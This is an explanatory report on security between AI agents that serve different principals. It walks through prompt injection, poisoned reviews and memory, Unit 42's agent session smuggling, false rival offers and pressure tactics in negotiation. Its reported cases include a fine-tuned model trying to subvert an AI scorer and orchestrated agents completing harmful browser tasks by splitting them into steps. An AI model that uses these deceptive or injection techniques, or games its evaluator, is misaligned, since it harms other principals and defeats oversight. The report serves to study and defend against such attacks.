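# Inference-layer security between AI agents that serve different principals

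## What multi-principal agent systems are and where they can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that reads messages, uses tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and takes actions on someone's behalf. People and companies have begun to give agents work that involves dealing with other people's agents, such as haggling over the price of a trip or drafting a contract that two sides must sign. These agents answer to different parties, who often want different things. The security question is how one party can use its agent to harm another, and what would stop it.

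### Agents, contexts and principals

A language model on its own turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by running it in a loop. Software acts on the model's output, for example by running a database query or sending an email, and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the job is finished. The model's context is everything it reads before producing its next output. An agent's context usually includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, private data the user has supplied, the results of tool calls, and messages from anyone else involved.

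All of this reaches the model through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference vocabulary of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a web form.

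*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different parties, defines a principal as an entity that an agent acts for and is accountable to. A principal can be a person, a team, an organisation, or an automated system with delegated authority. A counterpart agent is another principal's agent that one's own agent is meant to deal with, such as the seller's agent in a negotiation.

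The security literature often uses "principal" in a different sense from this report. In access control, a principal is any identity that a system can recognise and grant permissions to, including a program. A security guide from AI Engineer mentions a "workload, or service principal" alongside users, and one from the software vendor Augment Code gives a sales agent its own "principal context". A paper that counts five principals may therefore be describing five agents that all belong to one company, which is a single principal in this report's sense.

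### One principal or several

Many systems have several agents but only one principal. For example, a company may run one agent that plans, another that queries a database and another that sends notifications, all for the same user. Qian and colleagues call a session single-principal if every agent in it is accountable to the same principal, either directly or through an orchestrator (an agent that assigns tasks to the others). A session is multi-principal if two or more independent principals each have at least one agent in it and no principal has authority over another's agents.

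The paper's main example concerns two software engineers, Alice and Bob. Alice's agent starts to fix a bug in how login tokens expire while Bob's agent starts to remove duplicated login code from the same files. Neither engineer can instruct the other's agent, and the result may be a conflict, overwritten work, or merged code that looks plausible but is wrong. The example is debatable because Alice and Bob are on the same team and presumably have a boss who could overrule both. But it does show that whether a system is multi-principal depends on who can instruct which agent, so even colleagues in one office can be separate principals. The paper's clearer cases are legal agents for two counterparties drafting one contract, and agents of competing organisations bargaining over supplies.

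Multi-principal systems lack some things that designers of single-principal systems rely on. No single party can impose a resolution to a dispute, and the records of who did what are spread across different organisations. The biggest loss for security is shared trust. Qian and colleagues point out that principals may have different goals and safety policies and, in adversarial cases, an incentive to misreport the facts.

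They also argue that existing protocols don't fill the gap. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) to pass tasks to one another, and they argue that both protocols assume one principal owns and trusts every agent involved. This is debatable for A2A. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026), a report in a Brazilian business magazine, describes A2A as a way for agents built by different companies to exchange information and coordinate. The two descriptions are compatible because a message format can work across companies without including rules for handling disagreements or checks on whether messages are true.

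### Where agents of different principals meet

The most concrete case so far is Project Deal, an internal marketplace at the AI company Anthropic. According to Exame, 69 employees each received an agent based on Anthropic's Claude models. Each agent had its employee's preferences for what to sell and buy, at what prices, and how to bargain. The agents then advertised, made offers and haggled in Slack channels without human intervention. They closed 186 deals covering more than 500 items, worth over $4,000 in total. Where Anthropic assigned models at random, agents running the more capable Opus model closed about two more deals on average than those running the smaller Haiku, and employees did not always notice that they had done worse. Some principals were thus disadvantaged without any attack, even though they were all colleagues and their agents all ran one company's models.

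Commerce with strangers is less advanced. In *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), the IT services company Cognizant demonstrates a consumer's agent dealing with a hotel's agent. Cognizant concedes in an earlier post, *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), that systems in which agents complete purchases are "not practical yet", partly because people do not trust agents to negotiate binding prices. In *Agents*, Choudary (2026) names two consumer-side products, Muse and Instinct, but expects them to transact only "eventually". Corporate purchasing seems to have moved faster. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts. However, the suppliers may not be using agents themselves, so this is weaker evidence of agents dealing with each other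 than the headline suggests.

Cognizant's post on the arbiter also gives an example in which a seller lists a holiday package at $1,050 but would accept as little as $910, while the buyer would pay at most $1,000. These private limits are called reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal, so the agents are bargaining over how to split the $90 in between. If the buyer's agent leaks its $1,000 limit, the seller's agent can ask for exactly that amount.

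### Three stages at which an attack can take effect

Someone who wants to cheat the buyer in that example could attack during training, when a developer fits the model's internal numbers (its weights) to data. If the attacker slips enough doctored travel reviews into the training data, the model might develop a lasting preference for one travel company. That preference would be in the weights before any negotiation begins, and it would be present wherever the model is used.

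Attackers could also target transport and identity, meaning the network that carries the messages and the credentials that establish who sent them. Someone who steals the seller's credential can write to the buyer's agent in the seller's name and ask for payment to a different account. Even if the agent's model reasons flawlessly, the buyer may lose the money because the message did not come from the seller. Encryption, signatures and careful key handling defend against these attacks.

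The remaining stage is inference, when the trained model reads its context and decides. An attack here can leave the model's weights unchanged and every signature valid. For example, the real seller's agent, writing over an intact channel, invents another customer who has just offered $990 and says the package will be gone in five minutes. The buyer's agent, which had been about to offer $930, offers $995 instead, and its principal pays $65 more.

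Published work supports distinguishing transport from inference. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reviews research on A2A and cites an analysis, A2ABreak, which found 11 vulnerabilities in the protocol that remain even when software follows the specification exactly. The review also cites work by Kim and colleagues in which an outside agent induced an organisation's internal tool to carry out sensitive operations through the meaning of its messages alone. That attack did not violate the protocol or escalate privileges, so fixing all 11 flaws would presumably not have prevented it.

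Other papers classify attacks differently. Vassilev and colleagues draw a major division between attacks on training and attacks on inference after deployment. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) has four domains. Three of them, input manipulation, model compromise and protocol vulnerabilities, correspond fairly well to inference, training and transport. The other, system and privacy attacks, mixes poisoned document stores with simulated social engineering and with attacks that infer what was in a model's training data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts 116 papers by layer in a numbered stack and, separately, by how an attack unfolds over time. The reason it gives is that attacks with the same label in OWASP's widely used list of risks can sit at different layers and need defences that do not overlap.

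"Inference layer" is not a settled term, and engineers also use it for the servers that run a model. From here on it means the stage at which a trained model reads its context and decides what to do, not training or the network that carries messages. If an attacker plants a document months before an agent reads it, the attack still belongs to the inference layer, because it takes effect when the agent reads the document. A message from a correctly identified stranger that opens "I am your client's accountant" is also an inference-layer attack, because no credential is false and the attack depends on the model treating the claim as true.

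### The established vocabulary of attacks

Most research on attacks at inference concerns prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from an unauthorised source as if it were an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues similarly define it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. Prompt injection is direct when the system's own user supplies the text and indirect when a third party plants it somewhere the model will read. The table compares prompt injection with related attacks.

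| Attack | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's input | A customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and print its system prompt |
| Jailbreak | The user's input, with the aim of getting past restrictions on what the model may produce | A user has the model play a character without rules, who then answers a request the model would refuse |
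| Indirect prompt injection | A web page, file or database that the model reads | A line hidden in a supplier's brochure orders the reader's agent to forward its files |
| Poisoning of training data | Part of the data that developers train on | An attacker buys a lapsed web domain that a training set still lists, and replaces the pages |
| Poisoning of retrieved documents | A store that the system searches in order to answer questions | A false price list turns up whenever an agent looks up that product |
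| Memory poisoning | Notes that an agent keeps between sessions | A planted note that a supplier "is already approved" steers purchases weeks later |

The last two rows use "poisoning" more broadly than Vassilev and colleagues, who reserve the word for interference with training and treat control over documents that a model reads at runtime as the means of indirect prompt injection. The wider usage has caught on because the corruption lasts even though the model's weights are unchanged. Fiddler AI's *AI Agent Security Risks*, a vendor's explainer, points out that a planted document returns with every search that finds it, and that planted memory survives a reset of the conversation.

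Indirect injection can also travel from agent to agent inside a system whose agents all serve the same principal. In an experiment in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside email address. The plans of the orchestrator and the agent that read the database did not change, but the agent that sent the notifications changed its plan to include an email to the attacker. Each agent was separately protected by CaMeL, a defence against this kind of injection, but this did not secure the system as a whole.

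Threat research on multi-agent systems tends to use the same picture. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 attack routes and finds messages between agents among the most dangerous. Injection succeeded 31% of the time through these messages and 43% of the time through tool outputs. These rates cover only injection. The lie about the rival customer contains no instruction to inject, so a test of this kind would not detect it.

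### Where the concern came from

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report by more than forty researchers, sets out the broader concern about interactions between AI agents. It classifies failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a common goal, conflict is failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competing sellers. Seven risk factors contribute to these failures, including private information, difficulties with commitment and trust, and security.

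Hammond and colleagues argue that alignment, in the narrow sense of an agent doing what its principal wants, is not enough to prevent harm between principals. For example, a seller's agent that bluffs the buyer may be perfectly aligned with the seller. They also describe agents as "vulnerable extensions of their principals" because an attacker can use an agent to extract its principal's private information or to bring about actions the principal would not want.

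Their own experimental evidence was slight. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how prompt injection can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would do the scoring, it tried to subvert the scorer in 4% of cases. When told that humans would, it never tried. The model was weak and had been given a strong hint, so the result is weak evidence of how often current agents would do the same. It does show an agent attacking another agent without being told to.

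The report took the name "multi-agent security" from earlier work led by Christian Schroeder de Witt, who also co-wrote the report. In a 2025 paper, revised in April 2026, he and his collaborators have since argued that interacting agents need their own security field, because some threats arise or grow only when agents interact, and because a system made of safe components is not necessarily safe. The applicant-database experiment is a small example of the second problem.

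### What a threat model has to state

Hammond and colleagues also complained that the threat models behind safety testing had a malicious human user in mind, rather than other agents. A threat model is a statement of what a defence is supposed to withstand, and without one a claim that an agent is "secure" has no content. It has to name at least four things:

- the protected party;
- the asset, meaning what that party stands to lose;
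- the adversary's position;
- the adversary's abilities, including what it knows.

The protected party is obvious in a single-principal system, but has to be chosen when there are several principals, because a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each threaten the other's principal, and a measure that protects one principal may expose the other. The asset at risk often fits awkwardly into older security lists. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into disrupting availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. A leaked reservation price is plainly a privacy loss, but a bad bargain is harder to classify. It might count as an integrity violation, since the agent ends up serving the attacker's objective, but then the threat model has to define where hard bargaining ends and attack begins.

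The counterpart agent differs most from the attackers in the standard vocabulary in its position. The principal has invited it in, and the user's agent is there to read and answer its messages, so blocking them would also block the deal. The counterpart isn't the system's user, and it doesn't need to tamper with anything the user's agent reads.

An adversary's strength depends on how many messages it can send, whether it can try again later, and whether it can pose as several independent parties at once (security researchers call these Sybil identities). It also depends on what the adversary knows. If both sides rent the same commercial model, the seller can rehearse repeatedly against a copy of the buyer's agent before the real conversation.

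A usable threat model for the holiday package might protect the buyer, whose assets are the secret $1,000 ceiling and as much of the $90 as the buyer can get. The adversary is the seller's agent, which is correctly identified and can write anything it likes for as many rounds as the buyer's agent continues. It cannot forge messages, read the buyer's context or alter anyone's weights. Signing and encrypting the channel would not limit it any further.

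## How attacks between agents differ from prompt injection and data poisoning

A seller's agent that lies to a buyer's agent is arguably not just another case of prompt injection, so better injection defences may not solve the problem. Prompt injection works because a model obeys text that it should only have read. A buyer's agent, however, has to let the seller's messages affect what it does, because it could not negotiate otherwise.

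### Why separating instructions from data would not stop a lie

Like the NIST vocabulary, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) trace prompt injection to the missing boundary between instructions and data. Web developers largely fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. Officials quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* say language models may never get an equally clean fix. Even such a fix would not protect a model from false claims, just as parameterised queries do not stop a database from storing a false delivery address. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would ignore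 an order to pay in a seller's message, but it would still have to decide whether to believe the seller's claim that "another customer has offered me more".

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines flawless separation precisely enough to prove theorems about it. The paper compares a real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. In one example, Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. Dongol still classes the agent as secure, because the attacker could have got the same calendar with a normal meeting request. If the agent also holds a private reset code and an injection makes it include the code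 in its reply, the agent is insecure, because no email could make the reference agent reveal the code.

In the calendar example, a burglar who has no intention of meeting Alice can request a meeting and learn when she will be away from home, even if her agent has a perfect defence against injection. The reference agent leaks the same information, so the leak doesn't count against the real agent. This is consistent with the paper's aim, which is to measure only what injection adds, and the paper explicitly excludes multi-agent systems. But a proof of this kind gives a buyer no assurance about what a seller could persuade the buyer's agent to do.

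Stricter requirements exist, but they would make negotiation impossible. Noninterference, a classic standard in computer security, would require that nothing the seller receives depends on the buyer's secrets. Any sensible counteroffer depends on how much the buyer is willing to pay, so the buyer's agent could not make one. Dongol rejects noninterference as too strong for useful agents in general. The paper's main theorem concerns a milder measure, which permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. This makes any plan secure relative to the reference agent, provided that each injection is a single tool call and some further assumptions about timing hold. But an agent that loses its sending tool can't reply to what it has read, so the negotiation would end with the seller's opening message.

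### A formal statement

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) defines prompt injection in terms of an agent's authority. Let f(x, s) be the sequence of tool calls an agent makes when it reads input x in system state s. An attacker appends text δ that poses as a system instruction, so the agent reads x ∥ δ (x followed by δ). This is a prompt injection attack if it changes the agent's tool calls and at least one of the new calls is outside the agent's authority.

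Ge defines the poisoning of retrieved documents separately. The attacker adds an entry to a knowledge base that several agents share, and crafts it so that a search for some target query returns it and corrupts the agent's decision. The input can be entirely harmless, because the corruption is in the stored knowledge. Poisoning the training data instead changes the function f itself.

The same notation can express a cross-principal attack, meaning the use of one principal's agent to harm another principal through what that principal's agent reads, says or does. Let m be the messages that the counterpart agent actually sends, h the messages that an honest counterpart would have sent in the same situation, and U the value to the agent's own principal of what the agent then does. The messages harm the principal if

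U(f(x ∥ m, s)) < U(f(x ∥ h, s)).

This inequality does not include the agent's authority, so it can hold even if every tool call is authorised, nobody has tampered with the model's weights and the stored documents are accurate. Defences against injection and poisoning seem likely to miss such cases. Some cross-principal attacks also involve an unauthorised action, which makes them prompt injections too.

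The definition's weak point is h, because nobody observes what an honest counterpart would have said. The word "honest" also needs some interpretation. An honest seller can presumably keep its costs secret and ask for a high price, but can't invent facts or use a pretext to get the buyer's private information.

### One negotiation and four attacks

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are negotiating over a refurbished laptop. The buyer would pay at most $900, and the laptop cost the seller $600. Splitting the $300 difference evenly gives a price of $750, which will serve as the benchmark of honest dealing for measuring losses, though real honest negotiations often end at other prices.

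The seller's agent could hide a line in the product description that is formatted like a system message and tells the buyer's agent to pay $1,000 immediately. If the buyer's agent obeys, the buyer pays $100 more than the laptop is worth to them. Ordinary software can prevent this, because a payment service can refuse any amount over $900 without understanding the negotiation.

The price cap protects the buyer less than it seems to, because the seller could inject an order to pay $899 instead. The buyer's agent has authority to make that payment, so the attack wouldn't count as prompt injection under Ge's definition, even though the model has obeyed someone with no right to give it orders. The more common definition handles this case better because it depends on the authority of the source rather than that of the agent.

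Alternatively, the seller could plant fake entries in a review database that the buyer's agent searches. The entries might claim that recent buyers paid $880 for the same laptop and liked it, so the buyer's agent will treat $850 as a bargain. The seller's agent then doesn't have to say anything misleading during the negotiation. Until someone deletes the entries, they will also mislead every later buyer whose agent searches the database.

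Or the seller's agent could lie. It falsely claims that another customer has offered $880 and will get the laptop unless the buyer pays $890. The buyer's agent pays $890, which is $140 more than the even split. The payment is below the cap, the message contains no order for the agent to obey as if it came from its principal, and the database is accurate. The agent also reasoned correctly given what it believed, because paying $890 for a laptop worth $900 is better than losing it.

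Finally, the seller's agent might have learned the $900 limit earlier, perhaps by asking what budget it should tailor its offer to. It now asks for $895 and refuses to go lower. The buyer loses $145 compared with the even split, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with any statement about the laptop or its price. The harm comes from the disclosure, so the right comparison is with a seller who did not know the limit. If the seller had guessed the limit from the buyer's offers, it would be hard to call this an attack.

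| | Injected order to pay $1,000 | Poisoned reviews | False rival offer | Holding out at a learned limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's authority | May describe the laptop but not give the agent orders | May be entitled to post reviews, but not fake ones | Invited to make offers and claims | Invited to make offers and ask questions |
| Foreign instruction | Yes | Not needed | No | No |
| Thing corrupted | The agent's choice of whose instructions to follow | The stored documents | The agent's belief about the other customer | Nothing, but the limit is no longer secret |
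| Standard of harm | The agent did something unauthorised | The entries are false and distorted the agent's decision | The buyer paid more than an honest seller would have got | The buyer paid more than a seller without the secret would have got |
| Persistence | As long as the text stays in the agent's context | Until someone deletes the entries | Usually one negotiation | As long as the seller keeps the information and the limit stays the same |

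The last row assumes that the buyer's agent forgets each negotiation. If it keeps notes, the false rival offer might leave a note that these laptops sell for $890, which would raise the price it pays next time. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) treats contaminated memory as a separate threat from prompt injection, but its tests begin with memory that is already contaminated, so they don't cover how the contamination happened. This omission is important for a negotiating agent because the counterpart may have put the false note there through a message that the agent was right to read.

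The lie is also hard to catch with defences that check what an agent is about to do. Ge concedes that nobody can list every authorised action for a task described in ordinary language, and so uses a second language model to judge whether each risky tool call is consistent with the user's original task. Five such judges blocked between 93.0% and 98.5% of malicious calls caused by injections and poisoned documents, though the simulated attackers did not adapt to the judge. A call to pay $890 for the laptop is consistent with the buyer's task of getting it for at most $900, so a judge that sees only the task and the call has no reason to block it.

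### Testing whether the interaction matters

Perhaps none of this has much to do with agents interacting. A gullible agent could believe in an imaginary rival customer just as readily if it read about one on a web page. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a way to find out in *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge" (security researchers' term for a survey that organises a field). They reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and distinguished four roles that interaction can play in an attack. They treat individual agents as "principals", so many of the systems they cover have only one owner.

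An effect is inherited if it stays largely the same when the interaction is removed. The injected order to pay $1,000 may well be inherited. To check, a researcher could put the same hidden line on an ordinary web page and ask a single agent to buy the laptop there. If that agent pays $1,000 just as often, the negotiation added nothing to the attack.

Interaction between agents amplifies an attack when a single agent is also vulnerable, but the interaction makes the attack more likely to succeed, or makes it spread further, last longer or do more damage. Showing this requires testing the same attack with and without the interaction. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for harmful requests by a malicious user in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave 100 harmful browser tasks to a single GPT-4o agent and to several arrangements of GPT-4o agents. The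 single agent completed 10% of the tasks, while an orchestrator with four specialist agents completed 31%. The orchestrator broke each task into steps such as a click or a form entry, and the specialists carried these out without refusing. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to 45%.

However, three other arrangements completed only 3% to 5% of the tasks, fewer than the single agent. Adding agents can therefore make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on how the developer connects them. All the agents worked for the same user, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents of rival principals, but it is a good example of the comparison with a single agent that a claim of amplification needs.

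Yang and colleagues use the term "composition-induced" for effects that appear only when agents or steps are combined. To show that an effect is of this kind, researchers have to test the parts separately as well as together. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies attacks in which a trigger in the user's request and a tampered template at a remote agent cause harm jointly. Yang and colleagues credit it with testing single fragments on their own, a control that most claims of composition-induced effects would need.

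The remaining effects are structurally multi-agent, meaning that the security property concerns relations between agents. Collusion is the clearest example. A single agent can't collude, so removing the other agents would leave no collusion to measure. The experiment has to keep the agents together and vary how they relate. For example, one benchmark in the survey removes or hides communication links between agents, and another compares models and coordination protocols while keeping the same restrictions on private information.

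The false rival offer doesn't fit neatly under one of these headings. The agent's willingness to believe the claim could be inherited, but the $140 loss is a difference between two bargains, and a bargain requires a second party. A good experiment would keep both agents and their limits the same and vary only whether the seller's agent deals honestly, which is the comparison between m and h in the formal definition. Another run, with the same false claim on a web page, would show how much of the loss is due to general gullibility.

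The instruction to deal honestly would need careful wording, because a seller's agent that never says anything false could still mislead the buyer by choosing which truths to mention. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment, *Lying with Truths*, in which individually truthful reports steered a group towards a false belief.

Few published evaluations include comparisons of this kind. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main contribution is evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 tested effects that might be inherited or amplified, but only six of the 21 also ran the attack on a single agent. Another group of 36, which overlaps with the first, tested effects with no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of the 36 compared different relations between the agents. Most of this literature therefore shows that attacks succeed in multi-agent systems, but not that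 the interaction between agents was responsible.

Independent principals are also rare in these evaluations. In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents was fixed, and in the other two, a single administrator let agents create a few new ones. Ten works used deception games or negotiations, which come closer to the laptop example. But an experimenter who assigns one agent to play the seller and another to play the buyer still controls both.

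Thirteen of the works report the standard measure, attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attack reached its goal. But they count different events, so a rate of 60% in one isn't comparable with 60% in another. In negotiations, a lie that costs the buyer $20 and a lie that costs $140 both succeed to some degree, so the buyer's average loss compared with dealing with an honest seller would be more informative than a success rate.

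Yang and colleagues describe each attack as a path from the adversary's position, through one or more interactions, to a failure of the whole system. The adversary may be outside the system, one of its users, in control of a member agent, or in control of shared infrastructure such as a message router. The seller's agent is a member agent, and its path leads through a message to a payment. An overpayment is hard to classify here, as it is under the NIST list of attackers' goals, though a leaked limit is easy. The closest of their seven families of risk may be a failure of goal integrity, but they require a deviation to cross an explicit boundary before it counts as unauthorised, and a payment of $890 doesn't cross one.

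### When the counterpart injects instructions

A counterpart agent can also use prompt injection. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it called agent session smuggling. A client agent sends a normal request to a remote agent over A2A. Before answering, the remote agent sends extra instructions over several turns in the same session. It then returns the answer the client agent asked for, so the user sees nothing unusual.

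Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a user's financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for news about the AI market. In one, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant sent hidden instructions that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's knowledge.

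The share purchase is a prompt injection by almost any definition, since the user had asked for news and the agent obeyed someone else's order to trade. It is also a cross-principal attack if the research assistant belongs to another party. The clarification questions are harder to classify, because a research assistant may legitimately ask what the user is interested in, and the financial assistant could have answered that without revealing its instructions. The questions were an attack more because of their direction and number than because of any single question.

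The post supports the view that the boundary between principals matters. According to Unit 42, the attack doesn't exploit a flaw in A2A and could work over any protocol that remembers earlier turns, but the risk is lower where one administrator controls all the agents. The post doesn't establish that a conversation makes the attack stronger. Unit 42 argues that a malicious agent can adapt and build trust over several turns, which would be amplification in Yang and colleagues' terms. But its evidence is two demonstrations, with no success rates and no comparison run that put the same instructions in a document. Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its own tests.

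One of Unit 42's suggested defences illustrates the difference between the two categories. The client agent would check throughout the session that the other agent's instructions still relate to the user's original request. This check might catch an order to buy shares when the user asked for news. It would probably miss a lie about another customer for the laptop, because that claim is relevant to the laptop's price.

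An attack by many agents is not necessarily cross-principal in origin. In July 2026, agents that Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes as a coordinated swarm attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but all of them belonged to OpenAI.

### Whether prompt injection already covers these attacks

Some definitions of prompt injection are broad enough to include the false rival offer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes attacks in which untrusted inputs manipulate a model's output to hijack the agent. The seller's message is untrusted and changes the output, but whether it hijacks the agent depends on how strictly one defines "hijack". OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering, though it specifies that a third party injects malicious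 instructions.

The two problems may also be converging in practice. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than crude commands to override earlier instructions. Someone who favours the broad definition could reasonably see a convincing lie as a later form of prompt injection.

The broad definition fails to distinguish a lie from the truth. Suppose a second seller really does have a customer offering $880, and their agent sends exactly the same message as the lying seller's agent. The buyer's agent again pays $890. If any untrusted text that changes what an agent does counts as an attack, then both sellers attacked the buyer. But the honest seller helped the buyer, who without the warning would have lost a laptop they valued at $900.

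The two cases differ only in whether the other customer exists, which no one can tell from the message or the model's response. An injected order to pay $1,000 is different because the sender has no right to give the buyer's agent orders, whether or not another customer exists.

People can use the broad label, but a defence that detects or ignores foreign instructions will treat the honest warning and the lie the same way. The buyer's agent needs a way to check the claim, or a policy for claims it can't check. An agent that never raises its offer in response to an unverified rival is immune to this lie, but it will sometimes lose a laptop to a real rival.

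### Whether this is just fraud

Another objection is that a false rival offer is ordinary fraud or sharp practice, and that guaranteeing a good price is not a security engineer's job. Sellers invented rival customers long before language models existed. If the lie is serious enough, contract law in many countries lets the victim undo the deal. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web, and considers all of them unlikely ever to be fully solved.

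The objection is right about some of these cases. A seller who asks for a high price, refuses to discuss costs or makes a good guess at the buyer's limit is just bargaining. If that counted as an attack, every buyer who paid more than $750 could claim to have been attacked. The formal definition therefore has to allow an honest seller to withhold information and refuse to compromise.

An act can be fraud and still be a security problem. Companies assign phishing, which is fraud by email, to their security teams because the design of mail systems and payment procedures affects how often it works. The design of agents probably matters at least as much, because a seller can rehearse on a rented copy of a popular model and then use the best lie on every buyer whose agent runs it, while a seller in a shop has to improvise a lie for one customer at a time.

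Legal remedies also depend on someone noticing the fraud. As Unit 42 pointed out, users typically see only their agent's final response, not the messages that led to it. A buyer who checked the purchase would see a laptop bought for $890, under the $900 limit, and would have little reason to ask whether the other customer existed.

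## Misleading another principal's agent with permitted messages

Suppose a car owner's agent books a service and is authorized to approve up to $400 of repairs. The garage's agent reports that the brake pads are dangerously worn, although they would last another year. The owner's agent approves a $300 replacement.

In this attack, the counterpart has permission to speak because the owner's agent asked for the report. The counterpart then makes a claim about the brake pads, which the owner's agent can't see to check. The agent changes its beliefs about the brakes and takes an action that is within its authority but costs its principal money.

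How far the agent should revise its beliefs depends on how often it expects garages to lie. Let p be the agent's initial probability that the pads are unsafe, and suppose the garage always reports unsafe pads when it finds them. If it also reports safe pads as unsafe with probability q, then after such a report the probability that they really are unsafe is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is 20% and garages never lie (q = 0), the report makes the agent certain that the pads are unsafe. If garages lie about half of all safe pads, the probability rises only to 33%. If they tell every customer the same thing (q = 1), it stays at 20%. The wording of the report may be identical in all three cases, so the agent can't infer q from the message alone.

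A counterpart can also change what the agent thinks its principal wants. Few car owners specify a brand of brake pad, so the garage's agent might argue that a careful parent would obviously choose the premium ones. The owner's agent then fills a gap in its instructions with the seller's suggestion. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 10,298 samples, separates this kind of influence from exploiting information that an agent has disclosed. Its influence tests cover financial advice, shopping and information, while its disclosure tests include bargaining.

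### Lies, selective truths, pressure and habits

A plain lie about the brakes is the easiest case to describe and often the easiest to check. The owner's agent could ask for a photograph or pay another garage to inspect them. But believing the claim will often save time or money, so the lie can still succeed.

True but selective reports are harder to catch. The garage might measure four brake pads and report only the thinnest. To catch this, the agent would have to notice that three measurements are missing and ask for them.

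Invented authority and urgency are usually lies too, but they affect how the agent decides as well as what it believes. A made-up safety regulation seems to leave the agent no choice, and a false deadline discourages it from checking. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters got an AI vending-machine operator to give away snacks and accept loss-making deals, partly by showing it fake official documents. The reporters were human, but another agent could have sent the same documents.

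Pressure can also work without a false claim. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses "capitulation" for cases in which an agent gives up its principal's position because of an ultimatum or a repeated demand. In the paper's example, an agent selling a used car for someone who wants at least $12,000 agrees to $11,500 after the buyer threatens, perhaps truthfully, to look at other cars.

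Finally, a counterpart can exploit an agent's habits. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that negotiating agents could work out the other side's priorities but often failed to benefit from them. When only the seller had information about the buyer's preferences, the buyer's utility score rose by 0.07 and the seller's fell slightly, because the seller made concessions without getting anything in return. A buyer who knew about this habit could wait for concessions. Waiting is normal bargaining, so this is more naturally called a weakness in the seller's agent than an attack on it.

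### How much free messages can convey

Economists studied the value of unverifiable claims long before language models. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an informed sender, who can send any message without penalty, and a receiver, who then chooses an action. Their main example can be applied to the garage. Let x be the amount of work the car needs, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the garage knows x. The owner chooses an amount of work y and wants it to equal x, so the owner's loss is (y − x)². The garage wants a bit more work than the car needs, so its loss is (y − x − b)², where b measures how far the two sides' interests diverge.

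If the owner believed every report, the garage would report x + b. An owner who knows this would subtract b, so the garage would exaggerate further, and precise reports stop being credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the garage reveals only which of several intervals x lies in. The number of intervals N can be at most the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, there can be two intervals, so the garage can credibly say only "minor" (x below 0.3) or "major" (x above 0.3). The owner responds with the midpoint of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A garage looking at a car with x = 0.3 would like y to be 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to prefer either report. With b = 0.05, there can be three intervals. Once b reaches 0.25, there is only one interval, and the owner learns nothing from the report.

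A buyer has less reason to believe what it is told when haggling over a price than in this example, because a seller wants a higher price whether or not its claims are true. The buyer should therefore ignore a claim about a rival customer, like the one in the laptop negotiation, unless something deters sellers from lying or some sellers are known to be honest. Reputation, penalties and checkable evidence can all make such claims more credible.

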